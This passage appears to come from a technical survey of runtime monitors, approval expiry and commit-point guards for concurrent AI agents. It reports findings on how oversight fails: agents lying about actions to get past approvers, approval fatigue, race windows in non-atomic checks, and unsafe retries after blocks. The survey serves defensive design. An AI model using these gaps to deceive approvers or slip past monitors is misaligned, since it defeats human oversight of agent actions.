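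The study used simulated approvers, with no human participants, and the results depended heavily on how the approver judged requests. When an agent lied about its action, an approver that compared the request with the task let through 54% of attacks when shown the agent's description and 3% when shown the generated one. An approver that believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible let through 54% with either description. Removing the explanation reduced this to 5%.

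ASU protects mainly against approvals that never covered the action. The signed description contains the arguments and an expiry time, but not the ticket's version or the vendor's status. If either the version or the status changes before the approval expires, the signature still matches.

### What expired approvals cost reviewers

Refusing an outdated approval often means asking a person again. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) measured this on 43 proposed actions, including 15 whose approval became invalid after it was given. A monitor that checked each action only once identified none of the 15. A monitor that tied approvals to the state identified all 15 and stopped 14 before they ran. The other action had already started when the change came, so someone had to compensate for its effect. The second monitor sent 14 actions to a person, compared with 5 for the first.

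Asking nine extra questions to stop 14 outdated actions is reasonable, but the amount of extra work depends on which changes cancel an approval. When the monitor used a fingerprint of the entire state, it had to reconsider its decisions 74 times and cancelled five approvals unnecessarily. When it tracked only the facts relevant to each decision, it cancelled none unnecessarily.

Asking users more questions can also make their answers less careful. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, which some did to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do to the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and survey responses from software practitioners, warns that repeated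 approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver, so a monitor shouldn't treat them as evidence of what the user wants.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited. If an approval expires before it is used, the reviewer has to give attention to the same action twice. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who becomes less careful with every prompt. Attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the agent had to ask about everything, 62% when it never asked, and 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees. The exact figures depend on how quickly the researchers assumed attention declines.

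*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) reports that four of the five harnesses it tested, the programs that connect a model to its tools, let an approval request wait indefinitely. Someone who answers the next morning may be approving an action based on facts that are out of date. A harness could avoid this by refreshing the facts or withdrawing the request before the person answers. The paper recommends that stopping an agent should also withdraw all its open requests, so that a late approval has no effect.

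An approval's lifetime can also depend on how close the facts are to a limit. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, estimate it as

distance to the limit / average recent change per step,

up to a fixed maximum. Suppose a rule allows an adjustment to a sensor network only while it loses at most 10% of its data packets. If the loss is 6% and has been changing by about one percentage point per step, the approval lasts four steps. At 9%, it lasts only one.

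The tests covered five simulated systems that adjust themselves automatically. When an approved action had to wait eight steps, between 3.4% and 24.7% of approvals had become wrong by the time they were used, depending on the system. Using the estimated lifetimes reduced this to between 0% and 1.8%. These rates don't show how many sound approvals the method discarded, although average performance didn't suffer in the one system where this was examined. The method suits quantities that change gradually. But a manager can withdraw an approval at any moment without warning, so the approval itself still needs a check at the commit point.

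## Can several allowed actions together break a rule?

Two agents that take different actions at the same time can together break a rule, even if each has a current approval that covers exactly what it does. This happens most easily with rules about shared totals, such as budgets, quotas and stock levels.

### Two transfers and one budget

*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) gives an example. A team can spend at most 10 credits a day and has already spent 9. Two agents each ask to transfer 1 credit, one from Alice's account and the other from Bob's.

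| Step | Transfer from Alice's account | Transfer from Bob's account | Credits spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The monitor finds 9 spent and allows it | | 9 |
| 2 | | The monitor finds 9 spent and allows it | 9 |
| 3 | The transfer goes through | | 10 |
| 4 | | The transfer goes through | 11 |

Both checks were correct when the monitor made them, and either transfer alone would have been fine. A database that compares only the accounts the transfers change finds no conflict. The transfers conflict through policy state, meaning the changing facts that a rule depends on. Here, that is the team's total. The example resembles write skew, but a stricter isolation level wouldn't help because the monitor makes its check outside the transaction that carries out the transfer.

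The mistake is easy to make with a policy engine, a program that evaluates written rules separately from the application's own code. The engine can check a rule such as "no transfer above 10 credits" from the request alone, but a rule about the daily total depends on a number that changes, so the application often looks up the total and attaches it to the request. The engine then receives a total of 9 but no information about other transfers that are about to change it.

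Waiting for a person's approval makes the gap longer. If Alice's transfer needs a manager's approval, Bob's may go through while the manager is deciding. The monitor must then either let the team overspend or refuse a transfer the manager has approved.

### Policy-state serializability

Peng and Wu call the property that rules this out policy-state serializability. Concurrent operations have it if the same decisions and effects could have come from handling the operations one at a time, checking each against the policy state left by the one before. Let *S*ᵢ be the policy state just before operation *i*, *r*ᵢ the request, *Q* the facts that the rule looks up, *P* the rule and *E* the effect. Each decision must then be

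*d*ᵢ = *P*(*r*ᵢ, *Q*(*S*ᵢ, *r*ᵢ)),

and the next policy state must be

*S*ᵢ₊₁ = *E*(*S*ᵢ, *r*ᵢ) if *d*ᵢ is "allow", and *S*ᵢ if *d*ᵢ is "deny".

The order must also respect real time, so an operation that finished before another began has to come first.

A monitor that allows both transfers, and so overspends the budget, violates the definition. Whichever transfer comes first brings the total to 10, and the rule then forbids the other. A monitor that refused both would also violate the definition, because the rule allows whichever comes first.

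Peng and Wu's system, MasuGate, enforces this property by protecting scopes, which are names for parts of the policy state, such as "the research team's budget". The operator of the system that holds the state declares which scopes each look-up and each effect involves. The guarantee requires that, for every operation,

*R*ᴾ ∪ *R*ᴱ ∪ *W*ᴱ ⊆ protected scopes,

where *R*ᴾ contains the scopes that the rule reads, and *R*ᴱ and *W*ᴱ contain those that the effect reads and writes. If two operations share a scope, MasuGate must either run them in sequence, set aside what each needs, or confirm before the commit that the facts haven't changed.

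The proof orders the operations by when each one took effect or was refused. If one operation could change a fact that another's decision depends on, the two share a scope, so the first can't make that change between the second's check and its effect. Each decision is therefore the one the rule gives at that point in the order.

Protecting more scopes than necessary only slows things down, but leaving one out removes the guarantee. Suppose purchases also count towards the budget, but their declaration doesn't mention the budget. A purchase could then raise the total after the monitor checks a transfer but before the transfer goes through. An administrator's script that changes the budget without going through MasuGate would cause the same problem.

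### Keeping capacity aside while a person decides

For requests that need no human approval, MasuGate locks the relevant scopes, evaluates the rule and carries out the effect in one database transaction. In the budget example, the second transfer waits briefly, then MasuGate finds that the team has spent 10 credits and refuses the transfer. Other teams' transfers involve different scopes, so they don't have to wait.

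A database transaction shouldn't stay open while a manager decides. MasuGate has three ways to handle the wait:

- **Revalidation** releases the lock and evaluates the rule again when the manager answers. The team never overspends, but MasuGate may have to refuse a transfer that the manager approved.
- **A hold** makes the team's other transfers wait for the manager's answer.
- **A reservation** sets aside only the amount requested. If the team has 5 credits left and one transfer of 1 credit is waiting, the team can still spend the other 4. If the manager says no, the reserved credit becomes available again.

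This kind of reservation comes from a 1986 database method called escrow. Santos-Grueiro's reservation instead permits one specific action for a limited time, without setting aside any quantity. Escrow suits money, stock and quotas, but a monitor can't set aside part of a risk score.

Peng and Wu compared these methods in a test where one transfer waited a second for approval. During that second, 16 transfers by other teams arrived, along with one transfer that needed the same budget as the waiting one.

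| Method | Other teams' transfers completed during the wait | Competing transfer | Transfer awaiting approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lock for all teams | 0 of 16 | Has to wait | Goes through |
| Revalidation | 16 of 16 | Goes through | Refused despite approval |
| Hold | 16 of 16 | Waits about a second, then refused | Goes through |
| Reservation | 16 of 16 | Refused immediately | Goes through |

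Holds and reservations also preserved every approval in a larger test with up to 64 teams. With eight teams or fewer, all the unrelated transfers finished within the one-second wait. With 64 teams, only 12.4% did so with reservations and 7.5% with holds. Peng and Wu attribute the slowdown to queues in the prototype and its database.

### Results under heavy competition

In the hardest test of the budget rule, 256 transfers competed for a budget that could cover 50. Checking without protection let through an average of 79.4 transfers. Cedar, a policy engine that received the total with each request, let through 80.8 because it applied the rule correctly to an out-of-date total. Both of MasuGate's modes let through exactly 50, as did a single lock for all operations and a transaction with the rule written into its code.

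When each operation took almost no time, the single lock was fastest, and MasuGate handled about 89 transfers a second, 87% of the single lock's speed. When each operation included an extra 10 milliseconds of work, the single lock fell to 52.7 transfers a second, while MasuGate handled 86.4 because different teams' transfers could run at the same time.

The hand-written transaction was about as fast as MasuGate, but every rule change required editing the trusted code that moves the money. Five sample rule changes altered 22 lines of that code. With MasuGate, the same changes altered 18 lines of policy text and four lines of trusted code.

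Peng and Wu also simulated a purchasing process with several rules. Each of 256 workflows chose an item, checked the agent's daily running cost, the team's budget and the stock, waited for simulated reasoning or approval, and then placed an order. They included two tools for controlling agents in the comparison, Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and Omnigent. The table shows averages over five runs, except for the last column, which shows the highest number of violations.

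| System | Workflows completed | Valid workflows | Limits broken at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Governance Toolkit | 71.6 | 59.0 | 1 team budget and 1 item's stock |
| Omnigent | 107.6 | 66.2 | 8 users' daily costs, 8 team budgets and 1 item's stock |
| MasuGate, either mode | 70.6 | 70.6 | None |

A monitor can reliably enforce one limit and still let agents break another. Microsoft's toolkit enforced the daily cost limit in every run because it checks and charges that cost in one atomic step. But it made decisions about budgets and stock before the database updated them, and it didn't prevent those values from changing in between.

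All these workloads were scripted, without a language model. In the purchasing test, half of the workflows targeted the same few teams and items, which already had little capacity left. The results show what happens under heavy competition, not how often agents compete this way in practice. MasuGate also can't include an outside company's service in its database transaction, and Peng and Wu leave a method for such services to future work.

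### Agents that share memory

MasuGate protects facts that a rule reads. Agents also rely on facts they read themselves, such as a plan another agent wrote to shared memory. Khan defines four ways this can go wrong and arranges them in a hierarchy of levels. Level 0 prevents none of them, and each higher level prevents one more.

| Level | Failure it adds protection against | What happens |
|---|---|---|
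| 1 | Stale generation | An agent reads an item, and another agent changes it before the first agent's model has finished its answer |
| 2 | Causal cascade | An agent builds on another's work, which somebody then cancels, but the work built on it stays in place |
| 3 | Tool-effect reordering | An agent issues several tool calls in one order, and they take effect in another |
| 4 | Phantom tool | An agent chooses a tool, and somebody removes it before the agent can use it |

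Another failure, called split view, occurs when agents read different copies of the memory. The hierarchy assumes a single copy, so it doesn't cover this failure. Khan acknowledges that the levels are ordered partly for convenience, so a higher level doesn't necessarily prevent a more serious failure.

Tool-effect reordering shows why judging each call separately may not be enough. LangGraph, a widely used agent framework, starts all the tool calls from one model response at the same time. Khan gave models a five-step task that began with creating a database and ended with sending live traffic to it. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini issued several calls together in all 30 runs, and in 22 of them the calls took effect in the wrong order. In some cases, traffic went to a database that didn't exist yet. The conversation record still listed the results in the intended order, so a developer reading it would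 have seen nothing wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued one call at a time and never had the problem. Running the calls in sequence removed it for every model. The tools were simulated, with artificial delays, but the framework and the models' calls were real.

Khan measured stale generation in three workloads, using GPT-4o and 100 sessions for each.

| Workload | How the agents share information | Sessions with stale generation |
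|---|---|---|
| Plan and execute | One agent writes a plan, and another then reads it | 1% |
| Ticket triage | Three agents report, prioritise and resolve a problem, with some overlap | 35% |
| Edit and review | Both agents read a document before either changes it | 100% |

These rates mostly reflect how Khan designed the workloads. The 100% rate was guaranteed because both agents had to read the document first. Khan also searched 600 recorded runs of existing multi-agent systems and found no stale generation, largely because few of those systems had agents reading and rewriting the same item. But in a test modelled on published examples, stale generation occurred in 90 of 100 sessions where agents shared a workspace and in none of the 500 where they didn't.

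A stale reading doesn't always affect the outcome. Khan took cases where an agent had read an item before another agent filled it in, and ran the first agent again with the new value. The reviewer reached a different decision in all 43 cases, the engineer resolving tickets in 18 of 33, and the editor in none of 100. The editor was writing its own text and made little use of what it had read.

The lighter version of Khan's final check, which skips steps that write nothing, missed stale readings in three of the 100 triage sessions. In each, one agent filed a ticket twice, and the agent setting priorities read the first version and passed on its judgement without writing to the shared memory. As in the database anomaly caused by a read-only transaction, the problem involved a step that changed no data.

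### What locking and retrying cost

In Khan's measurements, locking added the most overhead in ticket triage, where agents had to wait for each other and retry. The final check added much less, but Khan measured the lighter version of it, and its 8% token overhead came from runs where Khan had set 5% of commits to fail.

A separate test gives a better idea of how the cost grows. Between 2 and 16 agents competed for shared items over 155 sessions with GPT-4o-mini, and any agent whose final check failed had to generate its answer again. The extra tokens came to about

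0.1% + 108% × abort rate,

or roughly one extra answer for every failed check. An abort rate of 14% therefore adds about 15%. Locking used almost no extra tokens in this test, but the agents had to take turns, and the estimated running time grew several-fold with 16 agents.

An agent's task usually involves more than one answer, so retrying it can take much more work. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that carry out whole tasks on shared systems. With two-phase locking, a standard database method, each agent locks an item before reading or changing it and keeps the lock until its task ends. A lock that would last milliseconds in an ordinary database can then last minutes. Agents also tend to read widely, such as by listing every program in a cluster, so they lock many items they don't need. If two agents have both read an item and both want to change it, each waits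 for the other to release its lock, and neither can continue.

MasuGate avoids most of this because it takes its locks only after the model has decided what to do. But the locks protect only the facts the rule reads, not everything the agent read while planning.

The usual alternative is to let agents work without locks and make any agent start again if something it read has changed. This can discard minutes of work over a change that doesn't matter. It also requires the software to keep an agent's changes private until the agent finishes, but on a live cluster, an agent often has to make a change and observe its effect before choosing the next step.

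### Repairing a plan instead of starting again

Lyu and colleagues give an example from a Kubernetes cluster where a faulty update has left three services running a bad version of their software. Agent A has to find and repair every affected service. Agent B has to create a "canary", a trial copy of one of these services that will later receive a small share of live traffic.

| Time | Event | Result |
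|---|---|---|
| Start | A lists the services | A finds three to repair, and the canary doesn't exist yet |
| 4.5 seconds | B reads which version the service runs | B finds the bad version |
| 6.1 seconds | B creates the canary | The canary runs the bad version |
| 8.2 seconds | A repairs the three services | Only the canary still runs the bad version |

Both agents reported success. If either had finished before the other started, the canary would have ended up with the good version. Giving each agent its own items to change wouldn't have helped, because A changed only existing services and B created a new one.

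CoAgent, the researchers' system, lets the agents work at the same time but fixes an order for them at the start. The final result should be the same as if they had worked one after another in that order. CoAgent uses four rules:

- A read leaves out changes made by agents later in the order.
- If an earlier agent changes something that a later agent has already read, CoAgent notifies the later agent. Its model decides whether the change matters and corrects only the affected steps.
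- If changes to an item arrive in the wrong order, CoAgent undoes and reapplies them as needed. Each tool saves the information needed to undo a change before making it.
- An action that can't be undone, such as a payment or an email, waits until all earlier agents have finished.

The fixed order keeps the agents from correcting each other forever. Suppose one agent must set *x* to *y*/2 and the other must set *y* to *x*/2. If every change triggered a notification to the other agent, each correction would cause another. CoAgent sends notifications only from earlier agents to later ones, so the later agent adjusts its value once and both can stop.

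In the canary example, CoAgent notified B when A repaired the original service, and B corrected the canary with a single command. Lyu and colleagues compared several methods on this case and nine others, with ten trials of each.

| Method | Time for the canary case | Correct canary | Average speed in all ten cases, compared with taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents take turns | 50.2 seconds | Yes | 1 |
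| No coordination | 31.8 seconds | No | About 1.5 |
| Two-phase locking | 53.1 seconds | Yes | 1.04 |
| Restart after a conflict | 63.7 seconds | Yes | 0.93 |
| CoAgent | 32.8 seconds | Yes | 1.4 |

Without coordination, only 13% of trials ended correctly. CoAgent's success rate came within about five percentage points of the rate when agents took turns. It used 15% more tokens than taking turns did, while restarting used 83% more. In five of CoAgent's 100 trials, the notified agent wrongly judged whether the change mattered. The agents used DeepSeek v4 flash, a low-cost model, so a stronger model might do better. Each case involved only two agents, whose tasks the researchers had chosen to conflict.

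CoAgent is less suitable as the only protection for a safety rule. Its guarantee depends on the agent responding correctly to a notification, which a monitor can't rely on. The guarantee also applies only after all the agents have finished. Until then, two agents could together exceed a shared budget, unless the operator has marked spending as an action that can't be undone. CoAgent can keep agents' plans up to date, but a strict spending limit still needs a guard at the commit point.

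### When the agent's reasons must still hold

An action can satisfy every current rule even though the agent's reason for it no longer applies. The purchasing agent in He and Yu's work might order parts within its budget after someone else has restocked them. Besides the stock level, the agent may have relied on a supplier's certificate, the company's spending policy and a manager's approval.

He and Yu propose a requirement called cognitive serializability, which covers all of these. The database changes must fit some serial order, as usual. Everything the agent was shown, including the policy, must also still be valid and unchanged at some moment, and stay that way until the database has permanently recorded the action. If an outside organisation controls one of the facts, it must guarantee that the fact won't change before then. Otherwise, the monitor refuses the action.

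The monitor needs to check that the text of a document such as a certificate is the same, which it can do with a digital fingerprint, and that the document hasn't been revoked or replaced, which only the issuer can confirm. The agent's own memory also needs protection, so the agent shouldn't record that it has placed an order until it has a receipt from the database, because the database may still reject the order.

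This strict requirement rejects an action if any of these facts has changed. He and Yu also define a weaker one, effect-compatible admission, which allows the action if it is acceptable under the current facts and policy. The monitor must consider all the facts together. Suppose an agent wants to order 60 units when the company has already committed to 20 and the limit is 100. If the commitments rise to 30, the total is 90, which is still allowed. If the limit falls to 80 instead, the original total of 80 is still allowed. But if both change, the total of 90 exceeds the limit of 80. A monitor that checked each change separately, using the old value of the other, would wrongly approve the order.

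He and Yu's evaluation contains an error on this point. It counts an order of 60 as valid when commitments are 45 and the limit is 80, although the total is 105. Their report that the prototype handled all 28 test cases correctly is therefore unreliable evidence of safety. The prototype added an average of 3.22 milliseconds to each commit, far less time than a model takes to reason.

The larger difficulty is recording everything the agent has relied on. Cognitive serializability covers only information that reaches the agent through tracking software, so it leaves out whatever the model learned in training. Tracking can also miss much of what an agent reads during a task. Lyu and colleagues cite S-Bus, a system that reconstructs agents' reads from their web traffic, where 74% of the reads in one set of programming tasks didn't appear.

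## Should every change stop a pending action?

A guard that refuses an action whenever a fact it was based on has changed will refuse many actions that are still safe. For example, someone may have corrected a typo in a record, or a counter may have gone up. On a busy system, such changes can arrive faster than an agent can redo its work, so the guard's designer has to decide which changes should stop an action.

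### Three guards

Zheng and colleagues compare three guards that differ only in what they test. Each runs at the commit point, atomically with the action. In the table, *s*₀ is the state the agent read, *s* is the state at the commit point and *u* is the action.

| Guard | Allows the action only if | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Any-change guard | Nothing in the system has changed since the agent's reading | *e*(*s*) = *e*(*s*₀), where *e* is a counter that rises with every change |
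| Version guard | Every item the agent read still has the same version token | *v*ᵣ(*s*) = *v*ᵣ(*s*₀) for every item *r* that the agent read |
| Condition guard | The action's safety condition holds now | *P*(*u*, *s*) is true |

In one of the paper's examples, an agent is about to promote a saved dataset, making it the official version. The agent has read that the dataset passed validation, that nobody has promoted it yet and that the policy allows promotion. The dataset's record is at version 1. The safety condition requires these three facts to be true and the data to be undamaged.

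| Change before the promotion | Still safe? | Any-change guard | Version guard | Condition guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The validation result becomes "failed", and the record moves to version 2 | No | Block | Block | Block |
| An audit counter in the record goes up, and the record moves to version 2 | Yes | Block | Block | Allow |
| Separate metadata show that an earlier operation did not take effect, and the record stays at version 1 | Yes | Block | Allow | Allow |

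The version guard can't distinguish the first change from the second, because both move the record to version 2. It would also allow a promotion that the agent proposed after reading a record whose validation had already failed, because the version would still match. A monitor that uses version tokens therefore has to evaluate the rule on the same version of the record that it later compares against.

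Version guards are much easier to add to existing systems than condition guards. Since 1999, web services have had a standard way to make a request conditional on an item's version. A condition guard requires a service that can test the condition and make the change in one step.

### Results in PostgreSQL

Zheng and colleagues tested the guards on 16 operations in job scheduling, data pipelines, storage and access control, such as restarting a failed job or disabling an account. They used five kinds of trouble: an outdated reading, a change that takes time to become visible, a timeout after the operation had gone through, a partly completed operation, and a change made by someone else. Each kind had one version that invalidated the pending action and one that was harmless, so a guard couldn't succeed by treating every sign of trouble as dangerous.

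The harshest test ran the guards in PostgreSQL and forced each change into the race window. Each guard had 3,520 runs: 1,600 with an invalidating change, 1,600 with a benign one and 320 with no change.

| Guard | Unsafe writes | Safe actions blocked | Tasks safely completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Any-change | 0% | 45.5% | 29.0% |
| Version | 0% | 36.4% | 38.1% |
| Condition | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

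All three guards prevented every unsafe write, but agents completed fewer tasks with either of the first two than with no guard. The condition guard blocked only unsafe actions. Some runs with a blocked action still counted as safe completions, apparently because an earlier attempt had already completed the task. In the other 900, the block left the task unfinished.

Testing the condition took almost no time. When nothing changed, the median run took 0.20 milliseconds with the condition guard and 0.18 milliseconds without a guard.

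The 45.5% only reflects the share of invalidating changes in the test. In another test, up to 16 other programs changed the records at their own pace. With one program and a gap of 0.05 seconds between the reading and the write, at most 1.2% of unguarded writes were unsafe. The table shows the results with 16 programs and a gap of 0.3 seconds, where the record changed in roughly three-quarters of runs. Each percentage comes from 400 runs.

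| Share of changes that were benign | Unsafe writes without a guard | Safely completed with the version guard | Safely completed with the condition guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66.0% | 37.0% | 38.8% |
| 30% | 49.5% | 33.2% | 49.0% |
| 50% | 38.5% | 31.0% | 57.8% |
| 70% | 24.2% | 33.5% | 77.8% |

If most changes are dangerous, a version guard blocks few actions unnecessarily. A condition guard is much more useful when most changes are harmless. An operator could estimate the share of dangerous changes from a log of past changes before deciding whether to write detailed conditions.

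The any-change guard performed badly even when the agent's own record rarely changed. With one other program and the short gap, that record changed in at most 0.5% of runs, but the guard blocked more than 90% of the actions because something else in the system had nearly always changed.

The same experiments show why the check must be atomic with the write. When the monitor tested the full condition just before the write but in a separate step, a change forced between the two steps got past it every time. When changes came at random times, at most 0.2% of writes were unsafe, so an operator who tested only that way could easily conclude that the separate check was enough.

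### Who should supply the version token?

A version guard needs the number of the version the agent read. The agent can include this number in its request, or the software that runs the agent can record and attach it.

Zheng and colleagues compared these options using actions proposed by three small models. They saved each proposal and replayed it under every guard, so any difference in outcome came from the guard, not the model. When the models supplied the version numbers, 4.9% of the proposals led to unsafe writes, compared with none when the software supplied them.

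All the unsafe writes came from one of the three models, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, at a rate of 14.7%. Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, tested separately, had a rate of 14.8%. In a newer set of proposals, the much larger Qwen3.5-27B still had a rate of 1.1%. A wrong version number often causes a needless block, but it can also match the record's new version by accident. If the record has moved from version 1 to version 2 and the model writes 2 by mistake, the guard lets the action through.

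Software can attach versions only for the reads it can observe. S-Bus missed 74% of agents' reads when it counted each step separately, because agents often use something they read earlier and still have in their context. In *S-Bus*, Khan (2026) found that a log of the agents' web requests for a whole session covered 99.8% of the items they reported using. But the agents reported many items they hadn't used, so Khan estimates that the true coverage is below 70%.

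A version guard can catch problems that nobody wrote a rule about, provided it recorded the relevant reads. In Khan's example, four agents are fixing a bug together, and one of them has read that the project uses PostgreSQL and is writing a script to update the database. Another agent then switches the project to SQLite, a different database program. S-Bus rejects the script because the shared description has a new version, without needing a rule that the script must match the database. The first agent then rewrites the script for SQLite.

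The disadvantage grows with the amount an agent reads. In the Kubernetes case with the canary, agent B began by listing everything in its part of the cluster, so all three of agent A's repairs changed something B had read. The method that restarts an agent after a conflict made B discard about 32 seconds of work, although only one of the repairs affected its task. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, who ran this test, point out that even an extra line in a log file can cause such a conflict.

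### When the condition leaves something out

A condition guard is only as good as its condition. Zheng and colleagues removed one part of the condition at a time and repeated the test with forced changes:

- Without the permission, the guard missed every case in which somebody else had changed it.
- Without the item's status, it missed 81.2% of the cases with an outdated reading.
- Without the check that the operation hadn't already taken effect, it missed a quarter of the cases with delayed visibility and a quarter of those with a timeout.
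- Without the check for damaged data, it missed nothing, because the check for an earlier operation covered the same cases.

None of the incomplete guards blocked a safe action, so users would have had no complaints to investigate and might have discovered the missing part only after an unsafe write.

Zheng and colleagues also tried five hazards that the full condition didn't cover, and all five got past the condition guard. So its perfect score in the main test applies only to hazards that whoever wrote the condition had thought of. The justifications for approvals described earlier have the same weakness.

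Sometimes the author knows about a fact, but another system stores it. When the permission was in another system and the monitor checked it just before the write, 9.1% of all writes in the forced test were unsafe. The rate was the same with no permission check, because each permission change came after the check. When the timing of changes wasn't forced, the rate was at most 0.5%. Completely closing the gap between the check and the write requires a reservation or some other agreement between the two systems.

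### A fact in another table

Even within one database, adding a missing fact to the condition may not be enough. Zheng and colleagues tried to repair a condition that depended on references in a second table. Including a query for those references in the write command didn't fix the problem, but locking the item before running the query did.

According to the *Transaction Isolation* chapter of the PostgreSQL manual, each command at the default level, read committed, reads from a snapshot taken when the command starts. If a command tries to change a row that another transaction is already changing, it waits. It then checks the new version of that row but still uses the old snapshot for all other rows.

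Suppose an agent may delete a dataset only if no report uses it, and a second table lists which reports use which datasets.

| Step | Transaction that adds a report | Command that deletes the dataset if no report uses it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Updates the dataset's row and lists the report in the second table | |
| 2 | | Starts with a snapshot that doesn't include the report, and waits for the dataset's row |
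| 3 | Commits | |
| 4 | | Rechecks the dataset's row, finds no report in its old snapshot and deletes the dataset |

With the repair, the deleting transaction first locks the dataset's row, waiting if necessary. It then looks for reports in a second command, which gets a new snapshot and finds the report. Nobody can add another report while the transaction holds the lock, provided that every program that adds one also locks or updates the dataset's row. A program that writes to the second table without doing this would bring the problem back.

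A serializable transaction can also protect a condition that involves several tables, if all the programs involved use serializable isolation. The fix that uses a lock works at PostgreSQL's default isolation level, but programmers have to know which row to lock.

### What agents do after a block

An agent may try again after being blocked. Zheng and colleagues tested four small models on 1,839 cases in which a change had made the proposed action unsafe, and compared several kinds of notice.

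| What the model received | Unsafe retries |
|---|---|
| A notice that the version had changed, with a new reading from a copy of the data | 48.2% |
| The same notice, with a new reading of the authoritative state | About 27% |
| A notice that the safety condition had failed | About 5% |
| A notice that named the failed part of the condition | 1.6% |

Rereading a copy of the state can repeat the original mistake. When an earlier operation had succeeded but its result was slow to appear, the models retried it 81.9% of the time. Reading the authoritative state removes this source of error, but the model still has to work out which fact rules out the action.

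More informative notices helped some models more than others. For Llama 3.2 3B, the most informative notice reduced unsafe retries by about 92 percentage points compared with the least informative one. For Phi-4-mini and Qwen3-4B, naming the failed part made no difference compared with reporting only that the condition had failed. All four models have eight billion parameters or fewer, so stronger models may need less help.

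A version guard can't provide the better notices by itself, because it doesn't test the condition. A monitor could test the condition after the guard blocks an action, purely to explain the block. If the condition still holds, the agent can read the new version and try again without changing its plan.

*LEANGUARD* (2026) found a similar but smaller effect with a monitor whose rules its developers verified in Lean. The agents it tested sometimes tried to act before meeting a requirement, such as looking up the user or getting confirmation. Explaining each refusal reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719 across five models. The share of refused actions that the agents later carried out properly rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. Task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be chance.

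Replaying saved proposals can't fully predict how a guard will perform in use, because a block affects what the agent does next. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) makes this point about monitors in general. With a fixed stream of proposals, we can calculate the best available trade-off between blocking safe actions and missing unsafe ones. Once blocking changes later proposals, results from fixed proposals, or from agents running without a monitor, may no longer show this trade-off. A guard that causes many retries also gives an imperfect monitor more chances to make a mistake.

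### Rechecking only what matters

*From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes ATR, a system that detects changes with version tokens and decides what to do about them by checking the conditions that justify the agent's action. ATR records these conditions, what the agent read, and how they are connected. When an item changes, ATR rechecks only the conditions that depend on it.

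In the main example, an agent proposes an £80 refund and waits for approval. The refund has five conditions: the order arrived, it was defective, nobody has refunded it yet, the amount is within the agent's £100 limit, and the agent has authority to issue refunds. Each of the following changes creates a new version of some record.

| Change during the wait | Effect on the conditions | ATR's response |
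|---|---|---|
| The customer's display name changes | None | Refresh the name and continue |
| The limit falls to £90 | £80 is still within the limit | Keep the action |
| A correction shows that the product wasn't defective | The defect condition fails | Have the agent plan again |
| The limit falls to £50 | The limit condition fails | Block |
| Another worker issues the refund | The "not yet refunded" condition fails | Block |

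A version guard covering all these records would stop the refund in every row, while ATR stops it in three. The designers specify in advance which failures lead to a new plan and which lead to a block. If several conditions lead to different responses, the strictest one applies.

Just before the refund, ATR rereads all the required facts and records their version tokens. The payment system then issues the refund only if the tokens it can check still match. Even a harmless change between these two steps makes the payment system reject the request, but ATR can recheck the conditions and resubmit it without the agent having to repeat its reasoning.

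Lyu, Ren and colleagues show that an action with a failed critical condition can't go through if five assumptions hold:

- ATR has a recorded connection from every fact that could affect the action.
- Each condition's test gives the right answer.
- Every change that could affect a condition also changes its version token.
- The token sent with the action belongs to the reading that ATR tested.
- The system that carries out the action checks the tokens and acts in one atomic step.

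This covers only facts whose tokens that system can check. In one test, the refund limit was stored separately from the order and fell after ATR's check. The system issued the refund in all 100 trials when it compared only the order's version, and refused it in all 100 when it also compared the limit's version.

### What the tests of ATR cover

ATR gave the expected response in all 210,000 runs of the main test. A version guard made the agent plan again in all 84,000 runs where the change was harmless, while a system without checks let through all 126,000 invalid actions. But these runs repeated only 15 cases, five each for refunds, repairs to cloud systems and purchasing. The business rules ATR uses also defined the right answers, so the test confirms that ATR applies those rules correctly but doesn't show that they are complete.

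Selective checking saved time as the record grew. With 4,093 recorded reads, ATR took 9.3 microseconds, compared with about 2,600 for a method that searched the whole record. Both are negligible next to the time a model takes to reason. A larger saving would come from avoiding new plans, but the tests didn't measure this because they used no language model.

When the researchers removed the only connection to a critical fact in 1%, 5% and 10% of unsafe cases, ATR wrongly allowed about the same share of unsafe cases (0.95%, 5.05% and 9.97%). If designers aren't sure which facts a decision used, they can connect the decision to everything the agent received. This causes more rechecking but avoids missing connections. It doesn't help if they forgot to write a condition.

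ATR has a partial safeguard for that case. If one of these connected items changes and no precise condition covers it, ATR blocks the action or has the agent plan again, so an unfamiliar change stops the action as it would with a version guard. The safeguard works only if the agent received the item.

### Can the agent decide which changes matter?

CoAgent avoids the work of writing conditions by having language-model agents judge changes. Their error rate of one in 20 is too high for deletions or payments.

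The models in Zheng and colleagues' study were poor judges of their own proposals. They were more confident in a randomly chosen correct proposal than in an incorrect one 41% to 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A model can't judge a proposal by facts it never received, even when told to be cautious. Telling the models to consider outdated data and changes by others made no difference for Gemma4-8B and Qwen3-4B, whose proposals remained unsafe 41.7% of the time. Phi-4-mini's unsafe rate fell from 34.6% to 30.1%, but it also completed slightly fewer tasks safely.

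### Choosing between versions and conditions

The forced test gives a rough idea of the trade-off. The version guard blocked 1,280 safe actions, while a condition guard whose author had forgotten to include the permission blocked no safe actions but allowed 320 unsafe ones. With that mix of changes, the incomplete condition guard is better only if one unsafe write does less harm than four needless blocks. That could be true when the action restarts a job, but it is very unlikely when the action deletes a customer's data.

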